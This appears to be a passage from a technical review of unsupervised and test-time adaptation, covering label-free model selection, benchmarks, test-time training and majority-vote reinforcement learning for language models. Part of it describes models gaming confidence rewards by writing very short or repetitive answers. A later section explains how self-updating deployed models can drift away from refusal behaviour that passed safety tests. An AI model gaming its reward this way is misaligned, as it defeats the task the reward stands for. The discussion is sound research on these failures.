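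Importance-weighted validation multiplies the loss on each held-out source example by its importance weight and averages the results. This average estimates the target error under the same conditions that importance weighting requires in training. In the earlier stain example, with weights of 0.56 for pale patches and 5 for dark ones, the weighted error was 0.11. But if 12% of the held-out patches happen to be dark instead of 10%, the estimate rises to 0.13.

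You, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, proposed deep embedded validation, or DEV, to reduce this noise. DEV computes the weights from the network's features instead of the raw inputs, using a domain classifier. Adapted features usually differ less between domains, which keeps the weights smaller. DEV also uses the fact that the weights should average 1. If L stands for the weighted losses and W for the weights, then

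DEV = mean(L) − Cov(L, W)/Var(W) × (mean(W) − 1)

In the sample with 12% dark patches, the weights average 1.09, which is 0.09 above 1, and the covariance divided by the variance is 0.22. DEV therefore subtracts 0.22 × 0.09, or about 0.02, which brings the estimate back to 0.11. When the weights are nearly equal, the variance is close to zero, and dividing by it can make the score enormous. DEV can also give a wrong estimate because of the features. In the counterexample with reversed labels, the features match perfectly, so all the weights are 1 and the weighted error equals the source error of 0.

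Other validators use only the model's outputs on target inputs:

- Prediction entropy, averaged over the inputs, is low when the model is confident.
- Information maximization is SHOT's loss with the sign reversed, so it is high when predictions are both confident and varied.
- The nuclear norm treats the predictions as a matrix with a row for each input and a column for each class, and adds up the matrix's singular values. It also rewards confidence and variety.
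- Soft neighborhood density, or SND, measures how similar each input's features are to those of every other input. It turns the similarities into probabilities and averages their entropy, which is high when inputs have many close neighbors.

Suppose a developer has 100 target patches, half of them with tumor, and three candidate models. The first gives every patch a 0.9 probability of its true class. The second has collapsed and gives every patch a tumor probability of 1. The third separates the classes perfectly but swaps their labels, so it gives every patch a probability of 1 for the wrong class. SND uses the predictions as its features.

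| Model | Accuracy | Entropy (lower is better) | Information maximization | Nuclear norm | SND |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 0.9 confidence | 100% | 0.325 | 0.368 | 12.7 | 3.89 |
| Collapsed | 50% | 0 | 0 | 10.0 | 4.60 |
| Names swapped | 0% | 0 | 0.693 | 14.1 | 3.89 |

The collapsed model, which predicts the same class for every input, has a perfect entropy score and the best soft neighborhood density (SND). It ranks last on information maximization and the nuclear norm, but the model with swapped class names ranks first on both. Swapping class names never changes any of these four scores, so that model scores the same as one that is certain and always right.

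Circular validation, also called reverse validation, brings the source labels back in:

1. Adapt from source to target, and label the target inputs with the adapted model.
2. Adapt in the other direction, using the target inputs with these pseudo-labels as the labeled data and the source inputs as the unlabeled data.
3. Compare the resulting predictions on the source inputs with the true source labels.

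A collapsed model does badly on this test. If it labels every target patch "tumor", the second model will label every source patch "tumor" too. But if both passes swap the classes, the errors cancel and the score is perfect. The method also takes twice as much training, and it scores a whole training run, so a developer can't use it to decide when to stop.

*SKADA-Bench* (Lalou, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2024) describes MixVal, which blends pairs of target inputs and checks whether the model's prediction for each blend fits the pseudo-labels of the originals. Pairs from the same predicted class test how dense that class is, and pairs from different predicted classes test the boundary between them. A model that has collapsed to predicting one class for every input could pass, since its prediction for each blend would fit the pseudo-labels.

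### How much accuracy the missing labels cost

In a 2021 study, Musgrave and colleagues reimplemented methods from 20 papers and tried 100 random settings for each method on each of 19 transfers. Even when they tuned on target labels, the gains were much smaller than published ones. Papers from 2021 reported an average improvement of 32.5 percentage points over the source-only model on the Office-Home transfer with the largest gap. In the new tests, the largest gap was 12.7 points. Average accuracy over the twelve Office-Home transfers was 62.6% for the source-only model, 65.7% for DANN and 69.8% for the best method, MCC, which trains the network to confuse classes less often on target inputs.

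They then selected models with three validators on 11 of the transfers. The models with the highest SND scores did no better than chance on any of the 11, although other models in the same pool reached between 58% and 100% accuracy. DEV had the same problem until they discarded every model whose source accuracy was below 98% of the source-only model's. This filter did not help SND, so some models must have collapsed on the target while remaining accurate on the source.

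*Three New Validators and a Large-Scale Benchmark Ranking for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2022) extended the comparison to a million saved models from ten methods on 31 transfers. It also proposed ClassAMI, which clusters the features and measures how well the clusters agree with the predicted classes. The table gives target accuracy in percent, averaged over twelve transfers per dataset, for models selected with target labels and for models selected with the validator that suited each method best. ATDOC is a pseudo-label method.

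| Method | Validator | Office-Home, labels | Office-Home, validator | DomainNet-126, labels | DomainNet-126, validator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only model | None | 63.0 | 63.0 | 50.3 | 50.3 |
| DANN | Source accuracy | 68.1 | 63.5 | 57.2 | 50.3 |
| CDAN | Source accuracy | 67.7 | 63.7 | 57.3 | 50.3 |
| ATDOC | Nuclear norm | 67.3 | 64.9 | 55.2 | 54.5 |
| MCC | ClassAMI | 71.4 | 68.2 | 61.6 | 60.9 |

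With source accuracy as the validator, DANN and CDAN lost nearly all their advantage. On DomainNet-126, the unadapted model scored highest on this validator because adaptation had lowered source accuracy. MCC kept most of its gain. Across the ten methods, the average loss from selecting without target labels ranged from 1.7 to 6.3 points. A developer might lose more, because Musgrave and colleagues needed target labels to match a validator to each method.

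The losses can be far larger without source data. *Better Practices for Domain Adaptation* (Ericsson, Li and Hospedales, 2023) compared 15 validators on ten methods, covering training with source data, source-free adaptation and test-time adaptation. It split the target data into separate parts for adapting, validating and testing. The best validators worked better on target inputs that the method had not adapted to. Earlier studies had often not set such inputs aside. The table gives accuracy in percent for one method in each setting. V-measure, like ClassAMI, compares feature clusters with predicted classes. NRC is a source-free method based on neighboring features.

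| Setting | Source-only | Target labels | V-measure | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCC with source data, 21 transfers | 63.5 | 72.4 | 69.7 | 65.3 |
| NRC without source data, Office-Home | 56.5 | 64.9 | 62.7 | 40.7 |
| Tent, CIFAR-10-C | 70.6 | 84.8 | 84.1 | 83.2 |
| Tent, Office-Home | 57.0 | 57.2 | 55.9 | 2.4 |

In the last three rows, the developer could also have selected the source-only model. Choosing Tent's settings by entropy on Office-Home still gave an accuracy of 2.4%. The choice looked easy on the artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10-C, where almost any validator worked for Tent, but on Office-Home no validator selected a version of Tent or SHOT that beat the source-only model.

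Some methods are easier to tune because more of their settings work. Among the models that Ericsson and colleagues trained with source data, 43% of those from MCC beat the source-only model, compared with 25% from DANN and 15% from MCD, which trains several classifiers and uses their disagreement.

*SKADA-Bench* tests whether the same holds outside computer vision. Lalou and colleagues compared 20 shallow methods, which adapt fixed features without training a deep network, on 51 shifts in images, text, tables and brain signals. For each shift, they used nested cross-validation, setting aside 20% of the data for the final test and splitting the rest again to choose the settings. They repeated the outer split five times. They also tested several deep methods on four of the eight datasets.

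The correlation between a validator's score and target accuracy was 0.71 for circular validation, 0.56 for importance weighting and 0.34 for MixVal, but at most 0.06 for DEV, entropy and SND. Even the best two were unreliable for individual models, since a model scoring close to 1 could have an accuracy anywhere from 50% to 100%. DEV did much worse than plain importance weighting, despite being designed to improve on it.

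Among the shallow methods, simple linear transformations were the safest. One of these, linear optimal transport, raised accuracy from 59% to 82% on newsgroup posts and from 55% to 61% on brain signals, and it never fell below the source-only model on the eight real datasets. More flexible forms of optimal transport lost up to 10% of their accuracy when the settings were chosen with a label-free validator. Reweighting methods mostly stayed close to the source-only model. Among the deep methods, MCC raised accuracy on Office-Home from 58% to 66%, but no deep method raised accuracy on the brain signals, and DANN lowered it from 54% to 41%. As in the 2022 ranking, Lalou and colleagues used target accuracy to decide which validator to pair with each method.

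Another option is to tune on a labeled domain that is neither the source nor the target. The VisDA challenge and WILDS both supply one. The WILDS tumor task, for example, sets aside one of its five hospitals for validation. Few developers have such a domain, and the best settings for it may not be best for the target. Sagawa and colleagues had such domains on WILDS, but adaptation was still unreliable. Whether to adapt at all also depends on the expected gain. Kalluri and colleagues found that this gain shrinks with newer networks, so a smaller selection error is enough to cancel it.

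### Choosing settings for a live stream

A developer can't judge a test-time setting from one batch, because each update changes the model that receives the next batch. In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) built TTAB, a benchmark of ten test-time methods, and found that this dependence makes settings exceedingly difficult to choose. They also found that the benefit of adapting varied greatly with the pre-trained model, and that no method handled all the common kinds of shift, even with settings tuned on target labels.

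In *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy seven methods lose on five datasets when their settings are chosen without labels. They tried eight combinations of step size and momentum for each method that needed them, plus eight more for EATA and SAR, which have additional settings. The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet-C with ten images per batch, where the source-only model scored 18.0%. The consistency validator checks whether predictions stay the same for altered copies of an image. AdaContrast trains the whole network to give such copies similar features and predictions.

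| Method | Entropy | Consistency | Source accuracy | 100 target labels | All target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 1.5 | 29.8 | 28.0 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| EATA | 2.0 | 23.4 | 28.9 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| SAR | 8.4 | 31.2 | 27.1 | 30.9 | 31.3 |
| AdaContrast | 33.3 | 3.9 | 33.3 | 31.8 | 33.3 |
| MEMO | 22.6 | 24.4 | 24.2 | 23.6 | 25.0 |

Validators worked very poorly when they measured the same quantity that the method optimizes. Entropy failed for Tent, EATA and SAR, which minimize it, and consistency failed for AdaContrast. In each case, the best-scoring settings had pushed the model into a degenerate solution. Consistency worked fairly well for the entropy methods. The choice of validator made little difference for MEMO because it resets after every image.

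The choice of validator also changes which method looks best. When tuned with all target labels, EATA ranked second on average and Tent sixth, but Tent did better than EATA with four of the five label-free validators. On DomainNet-126, even with perfect tuning, only AdaContrast (56.5%) beat the source-only model (54.7%).

Settings that work on one dataset may fail on another. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) proposes tuning on held-out ImageNet-C images and reusing the settings elsewhere. When Cygert and colleagues ran EATA on ImageNet-C with settings from CIFAR-100-C, it scored 14.6%, below the source-only model. The length of the stream also matters, as the CCC benchmark had shown for whole methods. When Cygert and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-100-C images ten times, Tent reached 28.7% with settings from another dataset and 60.4% with the best ones.

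Boudiaf and colleagues had found the same lack of transfer in 2022 and responded with LAME, a method that corrects the model's outputs and leaves its weights alone. It looks for probabilities that stay close to the model's predictions but are similar for inputs with similar features. If pᵢ(c) is the model's probability of class c for input i, qᵢ(c) the corrected one, and wᵢⱼ the similarity of inputs i and j, LAME repeats the update

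qᵢ(c) ∝ pᵢ(c) exp(Σⱼ wᵢⱼ qⱼ(c))

until the values settle. Suppose the model gives a patch a 0.45 probability of tumor, and its two nearest neighbors, each with a similarity of 0.5, have a probability of 0.9. The first update multiplies 0.45 by exp(0.9) and 0.55 by exp(0.1). After rescaling, the patch has a 0.65 probability of tumor.

LAME has no step size to tune, and errors can't accumulate in the weights. But it needs neighbors of the same class in the batch, which are scarce when a batch contains ten shuffled images from a thousand classes. In tests by Cygert and colleagues, it scored 17.7% on ImageNet-C and 54.3% on DomainNet-126, slightly below the source-only model on both. It should be more useful on streams where similar inputs arrive together. Batch size also affects Tent. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (2023) found that Tent's performance on CIFAR-10-C varied greatly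 between batches of one and 16 images, but much less between 16 and 128.

Most comparisons also set no limit on how long a method can take, whereas a camera keeps sending images while the model is still adapting. Alfarra, Itani and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Under Computational Time Constraints*, therefore sent data at a constant speed, so that slower methods had fewer samples to adapt to. In this setting, SHOT from 2020 outperformed SAR from 2023. Given the running times that Niu and colleagues reported, a stream just slow enough for Tent to keep up would let MEMO adapt to fewer than one image in 450.

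### Spending a few labels on the choice

In the tests by Cygert and colleagues, choosing settings with labels for 100 random target images usually gave an accuracy within one percentage point of the best, though on ImageNet-C the gap ranged from 0.4 points for SAR to 3.7 for EATA. So few labels can be enough because accuracy often varied between settings by much more than the standard error, which is up to five points for 100 images, and because comparing two models on the same images is less noisy than measuring each one separately.

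Musgrave and colleagues and You and colleagues object that anyone with target labels should train on them. In medical tests by Gu and colleagues, training on twenty labeled images per site produced a large gain, which suggests that training can be a better use of labels. But training has its own settings to choose, and a developer who trains on every label has none left to detect a collapsed model.

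Choosing the images to label can make each label more useful. Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, proposed CODA, which works with any set of candidate classifiers:

1. Add up all the candidates' predicted probabilities for each input, and use the most probable class as a provisional label.
2. Compare each candidate's predictions with these labels to estimate its confusion matrix, keeping track of how uncertain the estimate is.
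3. Compute the probability that each candidate is the most accurate.
4. Ask an expert to label the input that should reduce the uncertainty about the best candidate the most.
5. Update the confusion matrices with the true label, and return to step 3.

Labeling an input on which the leading candidates disagree can show which one is better, whereas a label for an input on which they all agree would raise or lower their estimated accuracies together. On 26 selection tasks with images and text, CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels in more than half the cases, and fewer than 100 in more than 80%. It beat earlier methods of this kind on 18 of the tasks. CODA's provisional labels will be poor if most candidates make the same mistakes, for instance because they have collapsed in the same way, and it may then need more true labels to correct them.

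CODA assumes that all the target inputs are available from the start. When inputs arrive in a stream, a developer has to decide whether to request labels now or save them for later batches. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) decides by comparing the estimated usefulness of the current batch with that of recent ones, after a warmup period. This rule has three settings of its own: the history length, the warmup length and a comparison margin. Varying each one changed the average error on three difficult sets of ImageNet-style pictures by at most 0.5 percentage points.

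## Do language models and vision-language models adapt in the same way?

Most of the methods so far rely on the fixed list of classes that a classifier chooses from. A language model instead writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It can still adapt without labels by training on its own answers or on the text it receives, though only the received text supplies true targets.

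### Training on the input

Test-time training began with images. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, used a network whose lower layers feed two branches. One branch names the object in a picture, and the other predicts the picture's rotation, which is 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Source training covers both tasks. For each test image, the method then does the following:

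1. Make cropped and mirrored copies of the image, and rotate them by known angles.
2. Take ten gradient steps on the rotation loss, which change the shared layers.
3. Classify the original image with the changed layers.
4. Return the layers to their earlier values.

An online version takes one step per image and keeps the changes.

The rotation labels are always right, because the program chose the angles. But the updates help only if getting better at rotation also helps with naming objects. After a small step of size α on the rotation task, the naming loss changes by about

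−α g_main · g_side

where g_main and g_side are the gradients of the two losses for the shared layers. The step helps if they point in broadly the same direction. In a test on video frames, updating raised accuracy on dogs from 15.5% to 21.6% but left accuracy on airplanes at 70.2%, perhaps because airplanes can appear at almost any angle.

On severely corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the online version had an average error of 20.4%, compared with 22.6% for a network trained in advance on the rotation task using both the source images and the whole unlabeled test set. Sun and colleagues suggest that the online version did better because it didn't have to retain features that worked on the source images, while the other network needed features that suited both domains. Later methods replaced rotation with other tasks, such as filling in hidden parts of an image, but Xiao and Snoek note that the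 side task still needs careful design.

Language models can adapt at test time by predicting the next token, which is already their main training task. A model can keep training on a text as it reads, an old idea called dynamic evaluation. It can also train on similar texts retrieved from a collection, as Hardt and Sun proposed in *Test-time training on nearest neighbors for large language models*. In both cases the text supplies the actual next token, so the model can't lower its loss just by becoming more confident, as it can with entropy minimization. It can still learn false statements if the text contains them.

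### Writing a long document into the weights

Recent designs use these updates as a kind of memory. In a standard transformer, each new token attends to all earlier ones, so the computation per token grows with the length of the text. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) limited attention to about the last 8,000 tokens. Their model stores older material by taking one gradient step on the next-token loss for every thousand tokens it processes.

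Ordinary pre-training prepares a model to predict well with its current weights, not with the weights it will have after such updates. Tandon and colleagues therefore let the model update itself while reading each training text, as it would at test time, and then adjusted the starting weights to lower its loss along the way. In a small network without attention, updates after ordinary training helped only slightly, but with this preparation the network did almost as well as one with full attention. At 3 billion parameters, the method had a slightly lower loss than full attention for contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, and at that length it was 2.7 times as fast. However, the weights hold a compressed version of the text that leaves out many details. To protect earlier knowledge, the updates change only some layers in the last quarter of the network, and each updated block also has a layer that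 stays fixed.

Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, adapted existing language models instead of training new ones from scratch. Their method reads the prompt once and records, in selected layers, the activations zₜ at each token and the internal state hₜ₊₁ at the next one. It then finds a change Δ to the layer's weights W that minimizes

Σ ‖P hₜ₊₁ − (W + Δ) zₜ‖² + λ ‖Δ‖²

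where P is a matrix learned in advance and λ penalizes large changes. With single numbers, suppose W = 1, z = 2, λ = 1 and the target P h is 3. The best Δ is 0.4, which moves the output from 2 to 2.8. The model writes its answer with the changed weights, and the method then restores the originals.

Across four models, this raised scores on RULER, a set of artificial long-text tasks, by 2.9 to 4.1 points. On questions about real long documents, it raised scores by 5.6 points with Llama-3.1-8B and 3.7 with Mistral-7B. Learning P takes additional pre-training, which might have helped, but an earlier method with the same amount of additional training did not score higher than the original models on RULER.

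Ouyang and colleagues' method keeps its changes for one answer, while Tandon and colleagues' method keeps them for one text. Tandon and colleagues' method also trains on the model's own output, taking another training step after every thousand generated tokens, so the model's mistakes can affect its weights for the rest of that text.

### Tuning a prompt for one image

Vision-language models such as CLIP classify an image by comparing it with a text prompt for each class, for example "a photo of a dog". Test-time prompt tuning (TPT; Shu et al., 2022) replaces the prompt's fixed opening words with adjustable vectors. It adapts these vectors to a single image, much as MEMO adapts a whole network, and resets them afterwards. Unlike MEMO, it uses only the altered copies of the image that produce the most confident predictions, and it trains far fewer parameters.

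Among its successors, DiffTPT generates more varied views with a diffusion model, and PromptAlign also matches the image's feature statistics to stored ones. Prompt tuning can do harm even though it updates few parameters. In the skin lesion tests described earlier, minimizing entropy by updating the prompts did far more damage than doing so by updating the layer normalization parameters.

### Rewarding the most common answer

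Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, used questions with short final answers that a program can compare:

1. Sample 64 responses to a question and extract the final answer from each.
2. Take the most common answer as the pseudo-label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to responses with that answer and 0 to the rest.
4. Use 32 of the responses to update the model, making those with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.
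5. Continue with the next question, keeping the changes.

Despite its name, the method resembles source-free adaptation more than test-time adaptation. The model has the whole set of questions from the start, and in the original tests it went through the set 10 to 80 times before its final evaluation. Zuo and colleagues left streams of new questions to future work.

The effect of the reward depends on which answer wins the vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, give a formula for the share p of responses with the winning answer. If training fully optimized one round's reward, the new share would be

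p_new = p e^(1/β) / (p e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

where β is the strength of a penalty for moving away from the current model. Suppose e^(1/β) is 2. On question A, 40% of responses are right and the wrong ones are all different. On question B, 20% are right, 35% share one wrong answer, and the rest are scattered.

| Round | A: right | B: right | B: shared wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 20% | 35% |
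| 1 | 57% | 15% | 52% |
| 2 | 73% | 10% | 68% |
| 3 | 84% | 6% | 81% |

Actual training moves the model in the same direction, but only part of the way in each round. He and colleagues proved that if the winning answer never changes and its share keeps rising, the model ends up giving that answer every time.

The original gains were large. The table gives percent accuracy before and after training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a broader set of mathematics problems, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions.

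| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost as much as it did when trained on the true answers to the same questions.

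Gains have been smaller in newer tests of models that already reason at length before answering. In *TTPO* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), voting rewards raised average accuracy on three recent competitions from 38.0% to 40.2% for Qwen3-1.7B and from 60.7% to 63.0% for Qwen3-8B. The paper's proposed method, TTPO, reached 45.2% and 65.3%. All the adapted scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, which a developer could not have identified without labels.

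### Where the parallel with self-training holds

The majority answer is a pseudo-label, so training reinforces a common mistake, as in the confirmation bias of classifiers. But the harm from a wrong label depends on how many answers are possible. If a two-class network wrongly labels a patch "tumor", any prediction that disagrees with the label is right, and training suppresses it. In mathematics, most responses that disagree with a wrong label are also wrong. On AIME 2026, *TTPO* found that Qwen3-1.7B's majority vote was wrong for about 85% of questions, but about 79% of the responses that disagreed with a wrong vote were wrong too. Suppressing those responses resembles training with the complementary labels used in source-free adaptation, which only rule a class out.

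Zuo and colleagues use this to explain why their method works on hard questions. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the vote was right for only 37% of questions, but 92% of the rewards matched those based on the true answers.

Even with reward accuracy that high, training can push the model toward a wrong answer. Suppose 2% of responses are right, 10% share a wrong answer and 88% are scattered among other wrong answers. The shared wrong answer is the most common, so only it is rewarded. Yet 88% of the rewards are correct, because the scattered answers should get zero. The update subtracts the question's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Each response with the shared wrong answer therefore gets +3, while every other response, including the right ones, gets −0.33.

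TTPO therefore penalizes responses that disagree with the vote. These penalties can be correct even when the winning answer is wrong. For responses that agree, it trains the model to match the token probabilities the same model produces when its prompt includes the winning answer. On question B, 65% of responses disagree with the vote, including the 20% that are right, so nearly a third of the penalties would still be mistaken.

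### How correct answers die out

Average accuracy can hide what happens to individual questions. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked each question through training, using three models and two mathematics benchmarks. The models could already solve 44.5% of the questions reliably. They learned to solve only another 0.7% and got worse at 21.6%.

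Most of the damage occurred in weaker models. On MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B got worse at 53.8% of questions and learned 0.2%, while Qwen3-4B got worse at 0.8% and learned 0.4%. The Llama results are hard to reconcile. On the questions that got worse, the share of correct responses fell by 63 points on average, which should lower overall accuracy by about 34 points, yet reported accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The two sets of figures may come from different stages of training.

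Correct answers often receive some votes early in training and then disappear. Among the questions that Llama-3.2-3B eventually got wrong or did worse on, the correct answer initially received about 58% of votes, but almost none in the last third of training. Lin and colleagues found that the flip rate, the share of questions whose winning answer changes from one step to the next, can serve as a warning sign without labels. It rises while votes are split between competing answers and falls as one answer comes to dominate. Accuracy drops only after the flip rate has fallen.

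Their method, TTRL-Guard, reduces rewards while the winning answer keeps changing, gives a small reward to any other answer with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skips questions that were once contested but now have a dominant answer. It raised average accuracy over four benchmarks from 42.3% with ordinary voting to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. It works best when the model starts with between 30% and 70% accuracy, and its settings may need tuning for each dataset. On question B, the correct answer has only 20% of the votes, so it would usually miss the small reward. A falling flip rate also can't show whether the model has settled on a right answer or a wrong one.

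### Errors that more samples can't remove

Why not just take more samples? Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, split the error of a vote into two parts. One is sampling error, which occurs when a limited number of responses produces a different winner from the model's true most likely answer. The other is a bias, which occurs when that most likely answer is itself wrong. With two possible answers, m samples and a probability ρ that a response is right, the chance of a sampling error is at most

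exp(−2m (ρ − ½)²)

More samples make this smaller but leave the bias unchanged. The table shows how often the vote is wrong.

| Samples | 60% of responses right | 40% of responses right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32% | 68% |
| 25 | 15% | 85% |
| 101 | 2% | 98% |

With enough samples, both questions produce a stable split of 60 to 40. Nobody can tell from the votes alone which question has the right majority. This is the same obstacle as in the earlier example of two worlds with identical inputs. The method in that study therefore addresses only sampling error, by updating more cautiously when the vote is close. It matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark.

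Another approach gives some votes more weight. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) weights each response by the model's confidence in its reasoning steps, so an answer with two confident votes can beat one with three unsure votes. It also allows different groups of responses to have different pseudo-labels. Together, these changes raised Qwen3-8B's average from 58.2% with ordinary voting to 62.2%. But the confidence scores come from the same model as the votes, so this approach can't correct a mistake that the model makes often and confidently.

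### Replacing the vote with a judge

A trained judge can bring in outside information. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Esmaeilkhani and Latecki (2026) asked vision-language models to name the object in a picture without giving them options. For one picture of a hummingbird, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "bird" in 21 of 32 samples and "hummingbird" in four. A reward based on agreement therefore favored "bird", and after training on such rewards, the model answered "bird" in all 32 samples.

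Their judge is the same model with a small set of additional weights, trained on labeled source data to decide whether a proposed answer is correct. If s(x) is the judge's log-odds that answer x is correct and f(x) is its share of the samples, the combined score is

z(x) = s(x) + w log f(x)

With w = 1, "hummingbird" wins if the judge's odds for it are more than 21/4 = 5.25 times its odds for "bird".

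| Test | No adaptation | Vote-share reward | Judge and vote share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | 26.2 | 16.2 | 36.9 |
| ImageNet-R | 40.4 | 30.0 | 58.6 |
| DomainNet paintings | 67.3 | 68.5 | 78.0 |

These figures are accuracies in percent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The vote-share reward lowered accuracy on five of six image collections for this model and on all six for another. Part of the problem was that an answer could be true but too general. The scoring required the exact class name, so "bird" was marked wrong for a hummingbird. A judge trained on ImageNet labels could learn to expect that level of detail.

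The judge also improved results on question sets it wasn't trained on. On chart questions, for example, the adapted model reached 85.9%, compared with 65.6% for the best alternative. But this approach needs labeled source data, so its data requirements are closer to those of unsupervised domain adaptation than to those of methods that use only the model.

No judge is needed when a program can check an answer. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses tools to check answers, so a wrong answer is not necessarily selected just because it is common.

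### Rewarding confidence instead of agreement

Entropy minimization also works on language models, but only temporarily. In one study, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with five rewards that require no labels: majority voting and four measures of the model's confidence in its tokens. With every reward, accuracy rose and later fell. Tuning delayed the decline, but even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 steps.

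The failures depended on how each reward was calculated. One reward multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response. If each token has probability 0.9, ten tokens give 0.35 but a hundred give about 0.00003, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two other rewards average uncertainty over the tokens. If a response has 100 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5, adding 100 repetitive tokens with an entropy of 0.01 roughly halves the average, so the model learned to repeat itself. A classifier that collapses predicts too few classes, but a language model can also increase its reward by changing the length or wording of its answers.

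Voting and self-certainty, which measures how far the token probabilities are from uniform, declined most slowly. In *Beyond Majority Voting*'s tests, voting gave larger gains than self-certainty. Qwen3-8B's average over four benchmarks rose from 47.6% to 58.2% with voting and to 52.1% with self-certainty.

The size of the question set also mattered. In 600-step runs with voting rewards, training remained stable on 32 or 128 problems but collapsed on 512 or more. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model's behavior only locally, which would make test-time use on a small benchmark relatively safe. However, this applies to average accuracy, and answers to individual questions can still get worse, as Lin and colleagues found.

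### New ability or sharper habits?

Zuo and colleagues argue that models can improve beyond their starting ability in this way. On AMC, a small Qwen model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above its original majority-vote accuracy. That original accuracy would have been the upper limit if training on each question had changed only the answer to that question. Training on one benchmark also improved results on others.

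He and colleagues argue instead that such training sharpens the model's existing preferences. They trained a model separately on each of 25 problems, using one of the confidence rewards. Its most likely answer changed from wrong to right on only two problems and from right to wrong on one.

The two findings are compatible, because the model uses the same weights for all questions. When He and colleagues trained on single problems where the rewarded answer was mostly wrong, the model still began to solve two other problems it had got wrong before. It may have learned a general habit that carries over between problems, such as finishing the reasoning and stating the answer in the expected form. Results from Zuo and colleagues offer slight support for this. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved from 25.9% to 71.2% on the easiest MATH-500 problems, but only from 22.3% to 39.2% on the hardest. Its responses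 to the easiest problems also shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 620. Since the model initially failed about three quarters of the easiest problems while writing such long responses, it probably had trouble with more than the mathematics.

A more direct test is to count the questions for which at least one of many samples is right. Sharpening can raise ordinary accuracy without raising this count, whereas new ability should raise it. On ImageNet-A, 32 samples from the original model included a right answer for 61.5% of the questions, but after training on vote shares they did so for only 36.6%. On questions about book covers, the original model had a right answer among its 32 samples for 64.6% of the questions, but after adaptation with the judge its majority answer was right for 74.3%. The model had thus learned to produce some correct answers that had been missing from its samples, though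 with the help of labels, since the judge's training data held out four of the eight question sets but not the book covers.

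## What changes for safety when a deployed model alters itself?

Training a language model on its own answers can also change how it responds to harmful requests. Developers usually test these responses before release, for example by counting how many harmful requests the model refuses. If the model keeps learning after release, those results may no longer be accurate.

Safety test results apply to the weights that the developer tested, but every update produces new weights that nobody has tested. The update rewards confidence, agreement or task success. None of these measures safety, so nothing in the training objective preserves the behavior that passed the test.

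### How much of the old test still applies?

Even for a fixed model, a test gives only an estimate. If a model complies with none of 1,000 harmful requests, its developer can be 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than about 0.3% of requests of the same kind. The model may still comply with new kinds of harmful request, but while its weights stay fixed, each month of use adds evidence about them. If the model keeps updating, the evidence from earlier months is about weights that are no longer in use.

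An update that changes few of a model's responses can still make it much less safe. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, an update could turn every refusal of a harmful request into compliance while changing only 0.1% of all responses. Someone therefore has to measure the difference between the old and new models on harmful requests specifically. If the two models make different decisions about whether to comply on at most 1% of those requests, the compliance rate can rise by at most one percentage point, by the reasoning behind Ben-David and colleagues' bound.

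Behavior can change a lot even when only some weights are allowed to change. Tent trains only the affine parameters, and the network can still collapse. Small changes also add up. If each of fifty updates reverses the model's response to a different 1% of harmful requests, together they reverse half of them. Limiting the total distance from the tested model prevents this, but it also restricts what the model can learn.

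Discarding each update after use, as MEMO and Ouyang and colleagues' method do, is a better response. Each answer still comes from new weights, but the developer can test the whole procedure before release by letting the model update on a harmful request, recording its answer and restoring the weights. The results carry over to deployment because the model always starts from the same weights and each answer depends only on its own input. When updates persist, each answer also depends on all the earlier inputs and their order, and the developer can't test every possible history. The argument therefore applies mainly to updates that persist.

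### Learning from a mixed stream of requests

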